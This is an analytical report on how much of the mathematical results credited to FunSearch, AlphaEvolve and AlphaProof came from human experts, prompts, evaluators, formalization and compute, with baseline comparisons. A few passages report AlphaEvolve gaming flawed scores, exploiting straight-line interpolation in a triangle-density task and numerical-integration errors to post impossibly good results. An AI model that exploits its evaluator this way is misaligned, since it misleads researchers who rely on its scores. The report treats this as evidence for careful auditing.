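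Zhai and colleagues have since raised the bound to 2.2203 using FunSearch's symmetry. *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (Lu, November 2026) then proved that C is greater than 2.2292, a further gain about four times the size of FunSearch's entire increase. Lu's construction uses the 512-point cap set, which did not contribute to the 2023 bound.

### The inventory

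The run counts in the last column are for finding the full I(15, 10), which the complete system did in 2 of 5 runs. Nobody has published comparable ablations for the 512-point cap set. "No test" is worth recording wherever it applies. An inventory for another system can use the same four columns.

| Input | Who supplied it | Specific to this problem? | Result without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edel's construction and the six-dimensional cap sets | Mathematicians, before the project | Yes | The 512-point set alone gives a bound of only 2.181 |
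| Evaluator | Project team | Yes, but very short | No test; the loop would have no scores to select by |
| Greedy skeleton | Project team | Yes, though the greedy pattern suits other problems | 0 of 5 runs, with part of the greedy procedure still in place |
| Name and one-line description of the function | Project team | Yes | No test |
| Symmetry of admissible sets | Project team, from reading FunSearch's programs | Yes | Bound of 2.2184 |
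| Evolution of programs | Engineers | No | 0 of 5 runs when the model saw only the starting prompt |
| Separate islands | Engineers | No | 0 of 5 runs, though the sets were large |
| Two earlier programs in each prompt | Engineers | No | 1 of 5 runs with a single program |
| Language model (Codey) | Google | No | StarCoder: 0 of 5 runs, but better than the old bound. Random edits: at least 240 vectors short |
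| Inference compute | Google DeepMind | No | A single run has about a 3% chance of finding the 512-point set |

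## Tracing expert formulation and advice in AlphaEvolve's results

FunSearch's prompts contained little besides two short functions, so people had to build their mathematical knowledge into the program skeleton. With AlphaEvolve, experts can also put advice in the prompt, such as a description of a promising method, code from an earlier paper or the score to beat. This makes human help easier to give but harder to audit, because a single sentence in a prompt can change the result without leaving a trace in the final answer.

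### What changed after FunSearch

The table shortens a comparison of the two systems from *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What the model edits | One function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Model | Small; larger ones gave no benefit | Benefits from the strongest models |
| Programs sampled | Millions | Thousands |
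| Evaluation | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on specialized chips |
| Prompt | Earlier solutions only | Rich context and feedback |
| Scores | One | Several at once |

Davis finds the drop from millions of samples to thousands remarkable and unexpected. Part of the explanation may be that a single sample can now search through millions of candidates. In what the study calls "search mode", the model writes a program that looks for an answer, and the evaluator runs it for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds. Each new program starts from the best construction so far, so several programs in succession often contribute to the final answer. The number of samples therefore understates the computing used, since 5,000 programs running for 100 seconds each would take about 139 hours of processor time.

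AlphaEvolve has many more settings. Users can add background material to the prompt, vary its wording at random, show the model detailed results from earlier programs, or test candidates in stages so that weak ones drop out early.

### The headline results

DeepMind's first report covered more than 50 mathematical problems. By Davis's account, AlphaEvolve's solutions were at least as good as the best known on about 75% of them and better on about 20%, or 13 problems. The 75% includes the 20%, so by this account AlphaEvolve fell short on about 25% of the problems. If the 75% counted only matches, AlphaEvolve would have fallen short on about 5%.

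The best-known of the 13 is the kissing number in 11 dimensions, which is the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound from 592 to 593, while the upper bound is 868. People turned this into a search by fixing the number of spheres and penalizing each overlapping pair by the depth of its overlap. They accepted arrangements with a total penalty below about 10⁻²⁰, because a simple mathematical argument then shows that an arrangement with no overlaps exists nearby.

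DeepMind's in-house experts also learned how to pose kissing problems to AlphaEvolve. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, it did better when they asked for a time-limited search that improved the points and the search method together than when they asked for the points directly. The team later wrote lessons like this into the prompt of an assistant that helps new users set up experiments. These users may therefore receive expert advice that no one lists as a human input.

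The other famous result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices (square grids of numbers). Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49 multiplications of individual numbers, and AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 and works for complex numbers. Novikov and colleagues report that the system improved 14 matrix multiplication algorithms. Davis doubted the practical value of the 4×4 result because a complex multiplication takes three real ones, so the new method could be slower for real matrices. The University of Lille's catalogue now includes a later variant that also needs 48 multiplications but avoids complex coefficients.

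We know less about human hints in the matrix work. AlphaEvolve edited a program that searches for multiplication methods by numerical optimization, much as engineers train a neural network, rather than writing out the 48 multiplications directly. Google DeepMind (2025) published a list of the changes, which took 15 mutations and affected the optimizer, the starting values, the quantity to be minimized and the range of settings to try. People supply AlphaEvolve's starting program, so they probably made the decision to treat the problem as numerical optimization. The list doesn't include any advice the prompt contained, so we can't tell from it whether an expert suggested any of the changes.

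### From a first formulation to a record

The evidence on advice is much better for the 67 problems that Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner describe in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. The paper includes failures and compares attempts with and without a hint for several problems, including one about difference bases.

A difference basis for the numbers 1 to n is a set of integers in which each of those numbers is the difference between two members. For example, {0, 1, 4, 6} is a difference basis for 1 to 6, since 1 − 0 = 1, 6 − 4 = 2, 4 − 1 = 3, 4 − 0 = 4, 6 − 1 = 5 and 6 − 0 = 6. Mathematicians want to reach a large n with few members, so they try to make k²/n small, where k is the number of members. The example above scores 16/6, or about 2.667. The record before AlphaEvolve was a set with 128 members that reached 6,166, for a score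 of 2.6571. No set can score below about 2.434.

A literature search tool built on Gemini 2.5 suggested the problem, so the choice of problem was partly automated. The mathematicians then asked AlphaEvolve to choose both n and the set. Without expert advice, it could not beat 2.6571. When they showed it correct code for generating Singer difference sets, a construction mathematicians had known for decades, it reached 2.6390. This closed about 8% of the gap between the old record and the lower bound.

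To judge how much of the answer was already in the hint, we can work out the score that Singer sets guarantee. A Singer set uses arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock. On a clock with seven hours, the set {0, 1, 3} gives each of the differences 1 to 6 exactly once. There is a similar set with q + 1 members on a clock with q² + q + 1 hours whenever q is a prime or a power of a prime. To get an ordinary difference basis, place copies of the set 0, 1, 4 and 6 full turns of the clock from the start. With q = 31, this takes 4 × 32 = 128 members and covers every difference up to at least 6 × 993 = 5,958, for a score of 2.75 or lower. Larger values of q bring the guaranteed score down towards 2.667.

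Someone starting from the Singer code can therefore get within about 1% of AlphaEvolve's final score by hand. The search found the last 1%, which set the record. This experiment needed both the code and the search, but "AlphaEvolve improved the bound" leaves out the code. It would also help to know what a conventional optimization program could achieve with the same code.

### How much advice changed the results

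The table shows four comparisons from the study. For the first and third problems, smaller is better.

| Problem | Without the advice | Advice | With the advice | Best known before the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference bases | Did not beat 2.6571 | Code for Singer sets | 2.6390 | 2.6571 |
| Sign sequences | 200 terms | Try a multiplicative pattern | 380 terms | 1,160 terms |
| Nikodym sets | q² − O(q log q) | The size that is possible | q² − q^(3/2) + O(q log q) | q² − q^(3/2) + O(q log q) |
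| Constant in the Hardy–Littlewood inequality | 1.5 | Hints from a known construction | About 1.533 | 1.5675 |

In the sign sequence problem, each term is +1 or −1, and for any step length d, the running total of every d-th term must stay between −2 and 2. In a multiplicative sequence, the term at position 6 is the product of the terms at positions 2 and 3, and the same holds for any two positions with no common factor. The longest multiplicative sequence that meets the condition has 344 terms. AlphaEvolve's 380-term sequence therefore went beyond a literal use of the hint, but fell far short of the maximum of 1,160.

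The Nikodym hint is more surprising because it contained no method. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite plane, here one with q² points, such that every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to make the set small. When the mathematicians told AlphaEvolve only how small a set was possible, it immediately began to find much smaller ones and eventually matched the known size. Such a hint is available only when somebody already knows the answer, so rediscovering a known result with the target in the prompt is poor evidence of what the system would do on an open problem.

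Some of the most impressive results have no comparison run without expert advice. One problem asks for as many points as possible on a 64×64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had found 110 points and suspected that 112 were possible, but failed to find them in many months of trying. Georgiev and colleagues studied the earlier constructions and advised AlphaEvolve that the best ones were probably close to having a four-fold symmetry, that the axes might not meet at the exact centre, and that most points were probably near the edge. AlphaEvolve found 112 points after a few days. We can't tell from this how much the advice helped, or whether it was needed.

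Advice was not always necessary. One problem compares the number of distinct sums and distinct differences that a set of integers can produce. Without human hints, AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound on the constant involved from about 1.0598 to 1.1219. In another case, its results led the experts to correct their conjecture about exactly which pairs of constants make an inequality about polynomials true. They had asked AlphaEvolve for polynomials that would rule out all other pairs, but it could not rule out quite as many as they expected. When they looked at its polynomials, they realized that they had overlooked the consequences of requiring the roots to add up to zero. Another mathematician later proved the inequalities in the revised conjecture.

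The four mathematicians report that AlphaEvolve "always performed much better" when a subject expert used it, and that insightful advice almost always improved the results significantly. This is their judgement from experience, since they did not run a controlled trial comparing experts with non-experts. But they were well placed to see the difference, and the before-and-after cases are consistent with their judgement.

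### Scores that guide the search, and scores that fail

People also influence the result through the evaluator. One task was to arrange seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 so that each touches all the others. Counting the pairs that touch would give a near miss no more credit than a pair that is far apart. Two such cylinders touch exactly when their axes are 2 apart, so Georgiev and colleagues added up (2 − distance)² over all the pairs and asked AlphaEvolve to minimize the total. Small movements change this total, so it measures progress even before any pair touches. In two hours, AlphaEvolve brought it down to about 10⁻²³. Georgiev and colleagues say that continuous scores like this one worked better in some cases, but they give no figures for a discrete score on the cylinder problem.

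A score can also reward an incorrect answer. One test problem asks how few triangles a network can have if it contains a given fraction of all possible links. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks, each plotted as a point on a graph of triangles against links. The mathematicians joined the points with straight lines and scored the area underneath, with smaller areas scoring better. But the curve of true minimums bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two valid points can pass below it, through combinations that no network has. AlphaEvolve chose points that exploited this and reported an area smaller than the correct answer.

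The mathematicians fixed the error by replacing the straight lines with limits based on two mathematical facts. As links are added, the minimum number of triangles (as a fraction of all possible triangles) cannot fall, and it cannot rise more than three times as fast as the fraction of links. With these limits, the search converged on the correct curve. The mathematicians had noticed the error because the problem was already solved and the score was impossibly good. On an open problem, they could have mistaken such a score for a new record.

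The researchers' first problem went wrong in a similar way. They let AlphaEvolve propose any mathematical function, and it always produced a highly irregular one that exploited errors in the numerical integration. They had also made it use their own fixed set of transformations to improve each function, which restricted the search. They developed search mode, which now helps with many problems, in response to this failure.

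Even the choice of test cases can steer a search towards the answer. Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025×2025 grid so that each row and column has exactly one uncovered square. The mathematicians asked AlphaEvolve for a method that would work for any grid size, but scored it only on sizes that are perfect squares, as 2025 is (45²). AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for those sizes, but its results for other sizes were inconsistent. It also did not have to prove that no better tiling exists, which is the harder part of the problem.

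### Cheap and expensive models

Georgiev and colleagues also compared two language models on a problem about how evenly a function can overlap with shifted copies of its mirror image. The expensive model cost about 15 times as much per unit of input and 30 times as much per unit of output. Across 50 experiments with the cheap model and 20 with the expensive one, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls. If the calls were of similar length, using the cheap model would have cost about 7–13% as much. The cheapest way to beat the published record was to run the cheap model many times, for a few dollars in total.

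On the harder Nikodym problem, the cheap model could not find the most elaborate constructions. A record on an easy problem is therefore weak evidence of how good the underlying model is. Runs that sometimes used a cheaper model could also do better than runs that used only the strongest one, perhaps because the cheaper model added variety.

### Does it work without tuning?

In June 2025, Davis wrote that it was not clear how powerful AlphaEvolve was "out of the box". A system with many settings may perform very well with the right ones, but finding them can take an unknown amount of experience, insight and experimentation. DeepMind had not said how much of each AlphaEvolve's results required.

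The 67-problem study partly answers this. Preparing a problem took "only up to a few hours" on average, and Quanta Magazine reports that the team took up a new problem every day or two for a few months. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known solution for 23 of the 67 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other 8. A system that needed months of tuning for each problem could not have produced these results in that time. The problems come from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and the team was not expert in many of these fields. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta that a specialist might have got any one of the results in a few months.

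But the few hours of preparation were for experienced users. The four mathematicians say they got better at prompting AlphaEvolve with practice, and two of them worked at DeepMind. That time may also exclude later attempts with a new hint or a repaired score. The 11 outside mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* ran more than 2,300 experiments in three months, or about 200 each, and rarely ran just one per problem. DeepMind staff helped them formulate their first questions and then stayed available in a shared channel. In one exchange, a staff member explained that a search was failing because the score provided too little guidance, and worked out a better score with the mathematician.

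Davis's doubt therefore still applies to someone who sets up a problem once and accepts the default settings. But good evidence shows that, for practised users, AlphaEvolve works across many problems with little preparation. According to the study, experts using more traditional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements, so the strongest part of its case is the speed and range of the work.

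### AlphaEvolve's record since 2025

Later results came from the same mixture of human and machine work. In September 2025, Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan described using AlphaEvolve in theoretical computer science in *AI as a research partner*. AlphaEvolve found combinatorial structures that strengthened results about how hard certain optimization problems are to solve even approximately.

A preprint in January 2026 reported a more surprising discovery. Jordan Ellenberg, who had also worked on FunSearch, and four other mathematicians were studying networks that describe the ways of shuffling a deck of cards. At Ellenberg's request, Wagner ran AlphaEvolve overnight in October 2025 to look for parts of these networks that score high on a certain measure of complexity. It produced about 50 lines of code. Ellenberg noticed that the program shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was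 a power of 2, and the group then found that it was building huge hypercubes, the higher-dimensional versions of a cube. Ellenberg told Quanta Magazine that nobody had asked for hypercubes. As with FunSearch's symmetry, people recognized the structure in what the search had produced.

In May 2026, DeepMind's AlphaEvolve team listed a year of further uses. AlphaEvolve had helped solve problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, improved bounds for Ramsey numbers and the travelling salesman problem, and proposed a circuit that went into Google's next generation of AI chips. It had also cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. The list omits failed attempts and the hours people spent, so it is better evidence of usefulness than of autonomy. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a study of software for computing on encrypted data, a human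 programmer still supplies expert-guided instructions, starting code and an evaluator.

By December 2026, DeepMind's newest mathematical results no longer came from AlphaEvolve. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*, DeepMind's proof of one case of this number theory conjecture came from Cogentic, a system of several AI agents that uses Gemini 4.

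## Auditing the formalization and computing behind AlphaProof's 2024 olympiad score

Arithmetic is enough to check a circle packing or a cap set, but olympiad problems require proofs. Unlike FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, AlphaProof therefore depended on formalization in Lean when Google DeepMind applied it to the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems.

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) announced the result on 25 July 2024. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems, P1 and P6, and a number theory problem, P2. Only five contestants had solved P6. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, P4. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems, P3 and P5. Each solution earned full marks, for a total of 28 out of 42, one point below the gold-medal threshold.

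AlphaProof's full method came out in November 2025. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature, describes the system and makes it possible to check who and what produced the 2024 score.

### From a Lean statement to a proof

In Lean, a user usually builds a proof by applying *tactics*, small programs that each change what remains to be proved. For example, a proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P" can start with a tactic that assumes "P and Q". A second tactic splits the goal into Q and P, which both follow from the assumption. Lean then checks the complete proof, so it acts as AlphaProof's evaluator.

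AlphaProof's central model is a network with 3 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. It reads the current state of a proof, suggests tactics and estimates how many more are needed. The search loop, adapted from DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero, uses both outputs:

1. Starting from the problem statement, follow the most promising tactics until reaching a state that the search has not yet explored.
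2. Sample six tactics from the network.
3. Run each one in Lean, discard those that fail and merge those that lead to the same state.
4. Use the network's estimate for the new state to update the scores of the tactics that led there.
5. Repeat until Lean accepts a complete proof or the computing budget runs out.

In step 1, the loop chooses the tactic with the highest value of

Q + c × p × √N / (n + 1).

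Here Q is 0.99^(d − 1), where d is the estimated number of tactics still needed, so Q is close to 1 when the proof is nearly finished. The number p comes from the probability the network assigned to the tactic. From this state, n is the number of times the search has tried this tactic, N is the total number of times it has tried any tactic, and c controls how much it explores. The second term shrinks as n grows, which pushes the search towards tactics it has tried less often. When a tactic splits the goal into parts that all need proofs, the loop favours the part that looks hardest.

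The network learned in three stages. It first trained on about 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from code and mathematics. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs in Mathlib, the Lean community's library of mathematics. Finally, it tried to prove or disprove some 80 million Lean problems and learned from its successes. A Gemini model had produced these problems by translating about a million from ordinary language, usually in several ways each. Although a proof of the wrong statement earns nothing in a contest, mistranslations did little harm at this stage of training because the network could still learn from proving or disproving them.

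### Training on variants during the contest

AlphaProof solved P1, P2 and P6 with *test-time reinforcement learning*, because plain search was not enough. In this method, the network keeps training after it receives the problem. Gemini generated variants of the target problem, such as simpler cases, generalizations and possible intermediate steps, and ordinary software made more by systematically changing the assumptions and goals. The most promising variants were then used to generate others. In the published benchmark runs, up to 15 rounds of this produced hundreds of thousands of variants for each target. A copy of the network then trained on the variants and the target together until it proved the target. Each of the three olympiad solutions took two to three days.

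DeepMind stopped AlphaProof's main training and fixed all the settings before the olympiad released its problems, but the network's parameters kept changing while it worked on them. The network that proved P6 was therefore a specialist that did not exist when the contest began. This blurs the line between model and harness, so anyone describing what the model could do in July 2024 has to say whether they mean the general network or this specialist.

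Models besides AlphaProof were also involved. Gemini models translated the training problems, wrote variants and guessed answers, and AlphaGeometry 2 had its own language model.

### What people supplied

The inventory below uses the same columns as the one for FunSearch.

| Input | Who supplied it | Specific to the 2024 problems? | Result without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib, including about 300,000 proof steps | Lean community | No | No test |
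| About 100 elementary theorems, plus some definitions and tactics | Project team | No, but partly aimed at olympiad-style problems | No test |
| About 2,500 problems formalized by hand | Experts in Lean | No | No test |
| 791 example pairs of a problem and a variant | Project team | No | No test |
| Lean statements of the five non-geometry problems | Experts in Lean | Yes | The automatic translator got P1, P2 and P6 right |
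| Worked examples for guessing answers | Project team | No | No test |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | Another DeepMind team | No, but it handles only geometry | 21 points instead of 28 |

Gemini learned to translate from the 2,500 problems. Experts also wrote out their reasoning for about 50 of them, and Gemini produced similar explanations for many of the others. It was then trained on problems that had a correct Lean version. AlphaProof, using little compute, tried to prove that each new translation was equivalent to the correct one, and the translations it proved equivalent became training data. A modest amount of expert work thus led to a training set of about 70,000 examples.

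The additions to Lean look more like general infrastructure than hints. They filled common gaps, such as in simplifying fractions and lists, and Mathlib has since accepted many of them. DeepMind thanked Mathlib's contributors in 2024 and said AlphaProof would have been impossible without them.

AlphaGeometry 2 handled the geometry because Mathlib lacked much of the plane geometry that olympiads use, including incircles, and many of the problems were impractical even to state. AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model with a symbolic engine that works out geometric consequences. It solved P4 in 19 seconds after receiving a formal version of the problem. Its seven points raised the medal from bronze to silver, because AlphaProof scored 21 points and the silver threshold that year was 22.

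### Would automatic translation have changed the score?

A common objection to the result is that experts translated the problems into precise formal statements for AlphaProof, while contestants read them in ordinary language. If writing those statements is a large part of solving the problems, the experts deserve a large part of the credit.

DeepMind tested its automatic translator on 50 past IMO problems. With one attempt per problem, it translated 60% correctly. The percentages by subject work out to 13 of 16 problems in algebra, 10 of 13 in number theory and 7 of 21 in combinatorics. DeepMind also ran the translator on the 2024 problems as a side experiment, and it correctly formalized P1, P2 and P6, the three that AlphaProof solved. At its success rates on the past problems, it had about an even chance of getting all three right on the first attempt.

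The side experiment is good evidence that the experts' translations did not contain an insight only a person could have provided, but it does not show that the system could have entered the olympiad without them. Hubert and colleagues do not say how many translations they generated for each problem, or whether the translator could have identified the correct ones on its own. The experts could judge the translator's output because they had already formalized the problems.

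The translator had no correct version to compare against, so it relied on indirect checks. It looked for agreement among several attempts, rejected statements that were not valid Lean, and translated candidates back into ordinary language to compare them with the problem. It also tried to prove or disprove each candidate quickly, since one that is very easy to settle is probably mistranslated. A plausible mistranslation could pass all of these checks, and AlphaProof might then have proved it and Lean would have confirmed the proof.

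Such mistakes can be hard to spot. Joseph Myers, one of the two mathematicians who judged the solutions, explains several in *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, a guide to writing olympiad problems in Lean. For example, dividing by zero in Lean gives 0, and subtraction among the natural numbers stops at 0, so 2 − 3 = 0. A translation that looks literal can therefore mean something different from the original. People make these errors too. DeepMind's team had to correct miniF2F, a public benchmark in which some statements were false and others had contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved.

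Myers was unusually well placed to notice a bad translation. He chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems, and before the contest he had written his own Lean statements for all the shortlisted non-geometry problems, as he recounts in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, the Lean community discussion that Wieser (2024) started. He had formal solutions to P1 and P6 in advance and wrote one for P2 during the olympiad. Anyone can also check the published statements of these three problems.

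Before choosing manual translation, DeepMind consulted the two judges, Myers and the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers. They said they mainly cared whether the system could solve the formal problems, not whether it could translate problems under contest conditions. Hubert and colleagues also compare the Lean version to the translations that contestants receive in their own languages. This comparison is reasonable for P1, P2 and P6, but not for P5.

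In P5, contestants must find how many attempts a snail needs to be sure of crossing a board with hidden monsters. Stating this in Lean requires defining a strategy as a rule that chooses each path based on everything the snail has learned so far. DeepMind's experts failed to produce a correct version within the first day. Putting everything into a single theorem, instead of writing separate definitions first, probably made this harder for them. Myers used separate definitions, and he found no mistakes in his original statement when he later completed a formal solution.

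AlphaProof's 21 points should be discounted only slightly because of the translation objection. The objection matters more for claims about the range of problems AlphaProof can solve, since the translator was weakest in combinatorics, experts struggled to state P5 formally, and AlphaProof solved neither combinatorics problem. *The formal-imo benchmark*, DeepMind's collection of past problems, has a small bias of the same kind. It omits a non-geometry problem from 2012 because the team decided that formalizing it correctly was not worth the time, as Wieser explains in *formal-imo (discussion)* (Myers, 2025).

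For the 2025 olympiad, Myers prepared Lean statements that every AI group could use, which would have kept differences in translation from affecting the comparison. He reports that the groups working in Lean either did not know about his statements or preferred their own. DeepMind had switched to Gemini, which worked in ordinary language and needed no translation.

### Where the answers came from

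P1, P2 and P6 each ask for an answer as well as a proof. People did not write the answers into the Lean statements, which would have done part of each problem for the system. Wieser, a member of the AlphaProof team, confirmed that the system received a statement with the answer left blank, along with safeguards against filling the blank in a way that changed the problem.

The public version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, not AlphaProof, came up with the answers. With access to Python and a set of hand-written examples, it generated 500 candidate answers for each problem that required one. The correct answer was always among them, including for P5. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each candidate.

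| Problem | Wrong candidates refuted | Most that could remain out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 99% | About 5 |
| P2 | 98% | About 10 |
| P6 | 7% | About 465 |

The last column assumes that nearly all the candidates were wrong, so the true numbers may be lower. Many candidates may also have been different ways of writing the same answer.

The low figure for P6 makes sense given what the problem asks. P1 asks for all real numbers with a certain property, and one counterexample is enough to rule out a wrong set. P6 asks for the largest number of different values that an expression can take, for any function obeying a certain rule. The answer is 2, and ruling out 3 means proving that no such function gives more than two values, which is a large part of solving the problem.

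The main text of the Nature paper says AlphaProof refuted the vast majority of wrong candidates and isolated the correct ones. This is accurate for P1 and P2 but misleading for P6. Hubert and colleagues do not explain how the system arrived at the answer 2 from the remaining P6 candidates. It might have tried small numbers first. *AlphaProof and the IMO*, a detailed analysis of the solutions, points out that 2 is an obvious candidate. But an auditor would want to know whether a person or a program decided which candidates to pursue.

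According to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025), a correct answer without a proof earns at most one of the seven points, so most of the credit for these problems belongs to the proof search. The proofs also show signs of having come from a machine. The proof of P2 begins with a pointless induction on the number 12, and its entire substantive argument is inside the first case. The proof of P6 repeatedly applies the function's rule and works through a long list of cases, unlike any of the official solutions. Epoch AI considers this "grind it out" style a poor sign for harder mathematics, but it is reassuring for an audit because no expert would have suggested such a route.

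### How much computing it took

Google measures this work in TPU-days, each equal to one of its AI chips running for a day. Producing the translated training problems took about 100,000 TPU-days over the project, and the main training took about 80,000. One chip would need almost 500 years to do both. This computing is spread over every problem the system attempts, much like the engineering work on a reusable harness.

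The compute used to solve each problem is a separate issue. The table shows how AlphaProof's results on 258 past IMO problems changed with inference compute. The subject scores come from the paper's supplement.

| Computing per problem | Method | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | Search | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% | 33.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | Search | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% | 43.7% |
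| 50 TPU-days | Training on variants | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% | 53.9% |
| 500 TPU-days | Training on variants | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% | 58.3% |

Between the first and last rows, computing increases 360,000-fold and AlphaProof solves about 65 more problems. At 500 TPU-days each, the 258 problems would take 129,000 TPU-days, more than the main training run used.

Hubert and colleagues credit training on variants with raising the score to about 15 percentage points above that of a 12-hour search. But the result in the last row also used 1,000 times as much computing as that search. Search alone gained 10.5 points when its budget grew 360-fold, or about 4 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, it would have reached about 56% at 500 TPU-days, only 2 points below the actual score. This is a reason to want the missing comparison with search alone at 500 TPU-days, but it doesn't reliably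 estimate what training on variants is worth, because search might well have levelled off sooner.

These percentages also come from an easier task than the contest. Google's *The formal-imo benchmark* explains that its statements include the answer where a problem asks for one, so AlphaProof only had to find the proof. The benchmark scores also come from a later version of the system. In a thread started by Wieser (2025), *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a reader asked why the paper's results chart marks P2 from 2024 as unsolved when the paper also prints AlphaProof's proof of it. Nobody had replied by the end of February 2026. If the chart is right, success on P2 may have depended on the particular run or the budget.

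We know even less about the computing behind the 2024 score. DeepMind disclosed the time, two to three days per problem, but neither the announcement nor the paper gives the number of chips, so we can't tell whether AlphaProof ran on 50 chips or 5,000.

Contestants had two sessions of 4.5 hours, each for three problems. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked in the Lean discussion whether anyone could claim a silver medal after spending three days on one problem. Gowers, quoted by Scientific American, wrote that with that much time per problem the contestants "would undoubtedly have scored higher". Epoch AI thinks the time is not very relevant, because engineers can usually make a system faster once it works. Both views are reasonable, but they concern different claims. The extra time undermines a comparison with silver medallists, but it weakens much less the claim that a machine could prove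 P6, which no earlier system had come close to doing.

### What the announcement left out

DeepMind's 2024 announcement was more open than many. It stated in the main text that people had translated the problems and that some solutions took up to three days. But most of what readers needed to apportion credit wasn't published until almost 16 months later.

| | Announcement, July 2024 | Paper, November 2025 |
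|---|---|---|
| Translation | Manual | Done by experts, after consulting the judges; P5 not ready within a day; side experiment on automatic translation |
| Answers | AlphaProof "determining the answer" | 500 candidates per problem from Gemini 1.5 Pro, with refutation rates |
| Variants | "Self-generated" | Written largely by Gemini, guided by 791 example pairs |
| Training | Millions of problems over a period of weeks | About 180,000 TPU-days, including translation |
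| Hand-formalized training problems | Not mentioned | About 2,500 for the translator |
| Settings fixed before the contest | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Chips used during the contest | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The line about answers is the most misleading, since it credits AlphaProof with something that mostly came from a different model. The announcement indicates this only in its acknowledgements, which name a team that worked on "final answer determination". The Lean experts are also mentioned only there. Some details came out before the paper. By October 2024, the Lean community was discussing a talk in which David Silver, who advised the project, explained that Gemini proposed answers for AlphaProof to prove or disprove. *AlphaProof and the IMO* drew on a later talk by Thomas Hubert, who reported that the team had let the system run for an extra day on P3 in the hope of gaining one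 point.

DeepMind did not release its Lean statements of P3 and P5 in 2024. In September of that year, Wieser said they offered little beyond the versions other people had already written. DeepMind's translations of both problems became public in November 2025 with *The formal-imo benchmark*. The benchmark's statements include the answers, so its version of P5 is not exactly the one AlphaProof faced in the contest.

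## Testing a search system against simple baselines

AlphaProof's results don't include a baseline comparison with plain search at the full budget. An assessor who runs a baseline credits the more elaborate search only with what it achieves beyond the simpler method.

### How to run a fair baseline

The baseline should differ from the system in its search loop and in nothing else. Four things have to stay the same:

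- the model, or at least the model family;
- the knowledge in the prompt and the starting program;
- the formulation and the evaluator, including its tolerance for error;
- the budget, measured in whatever is scarce, such as money, evaluations or hours.

Tuning counts toward the budget too. Someone who tries twenty settings and reports the best run has used about twenty times the budget of a single run. The search system and the baseline both need repeated runs, because one run may be lucky. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) is a good example. It fixed the tasks, budgets and stopping rules beforehand, ran every method five times with each model, and compared the methods by both number of evaluations and LLM cost. The evaluation count included those that failed or timed out.

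Gideoni and colleagues proposed two baselines for systems like AlphaEvolve. The simpler one is independent sampling:

1. Write a prompt that gives the problem, the function to be written, the validity check and the time limit.
2. Send the same prompt to the model 2,000 times, with no record of earlier attempts.
3. Run each program for up to five minutes and score its output.
4. Keep the best valid result.

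The other baseline, sequential conditioned sampling, lets the model see some earlier work:

1. Get 20 programs from the same prompt and run them.
2. For each program in the next generation, pick three at random from those that ran successfully in the last one, and add them and their scores to the prompt.
3. After ten generations, start again from nothing. Six such trials give 1,200 programs.
4. Keep the best valid result from any trial.

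Neither baseline favours high-scoring programs when it builds a prompt. Systems such as AlphaEvolve have elaborate mechanisms for favouring them, and the comparison tests whether those mechanisms help.

### Nine AlphaEvolve problems at $20 each

AlphaEvolve is not public, so Gideoni and colleagues compared their two baselines with ShinkaEvolve on nine problems from DeepMind's first AlphaEvolve report. All three methods had a budget of $20 per problem and prompts with almost no mathematical advice. The baselines used Gemini 2.5 Pro, while ShinkaEvolve could also call two cheaper Gemini models. The team tuned ShinkaEvolve a little because it was not competitive at its default settings.

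In the table, an arrow shows whether lower or higher is better.

| Problem | Record before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality ↓ | 1.5098 | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality ↑ | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality ↓ | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
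| Erdős's minimum overlap ↓ | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets ↑ | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Distances among 16 points ↓ | 12.890 | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
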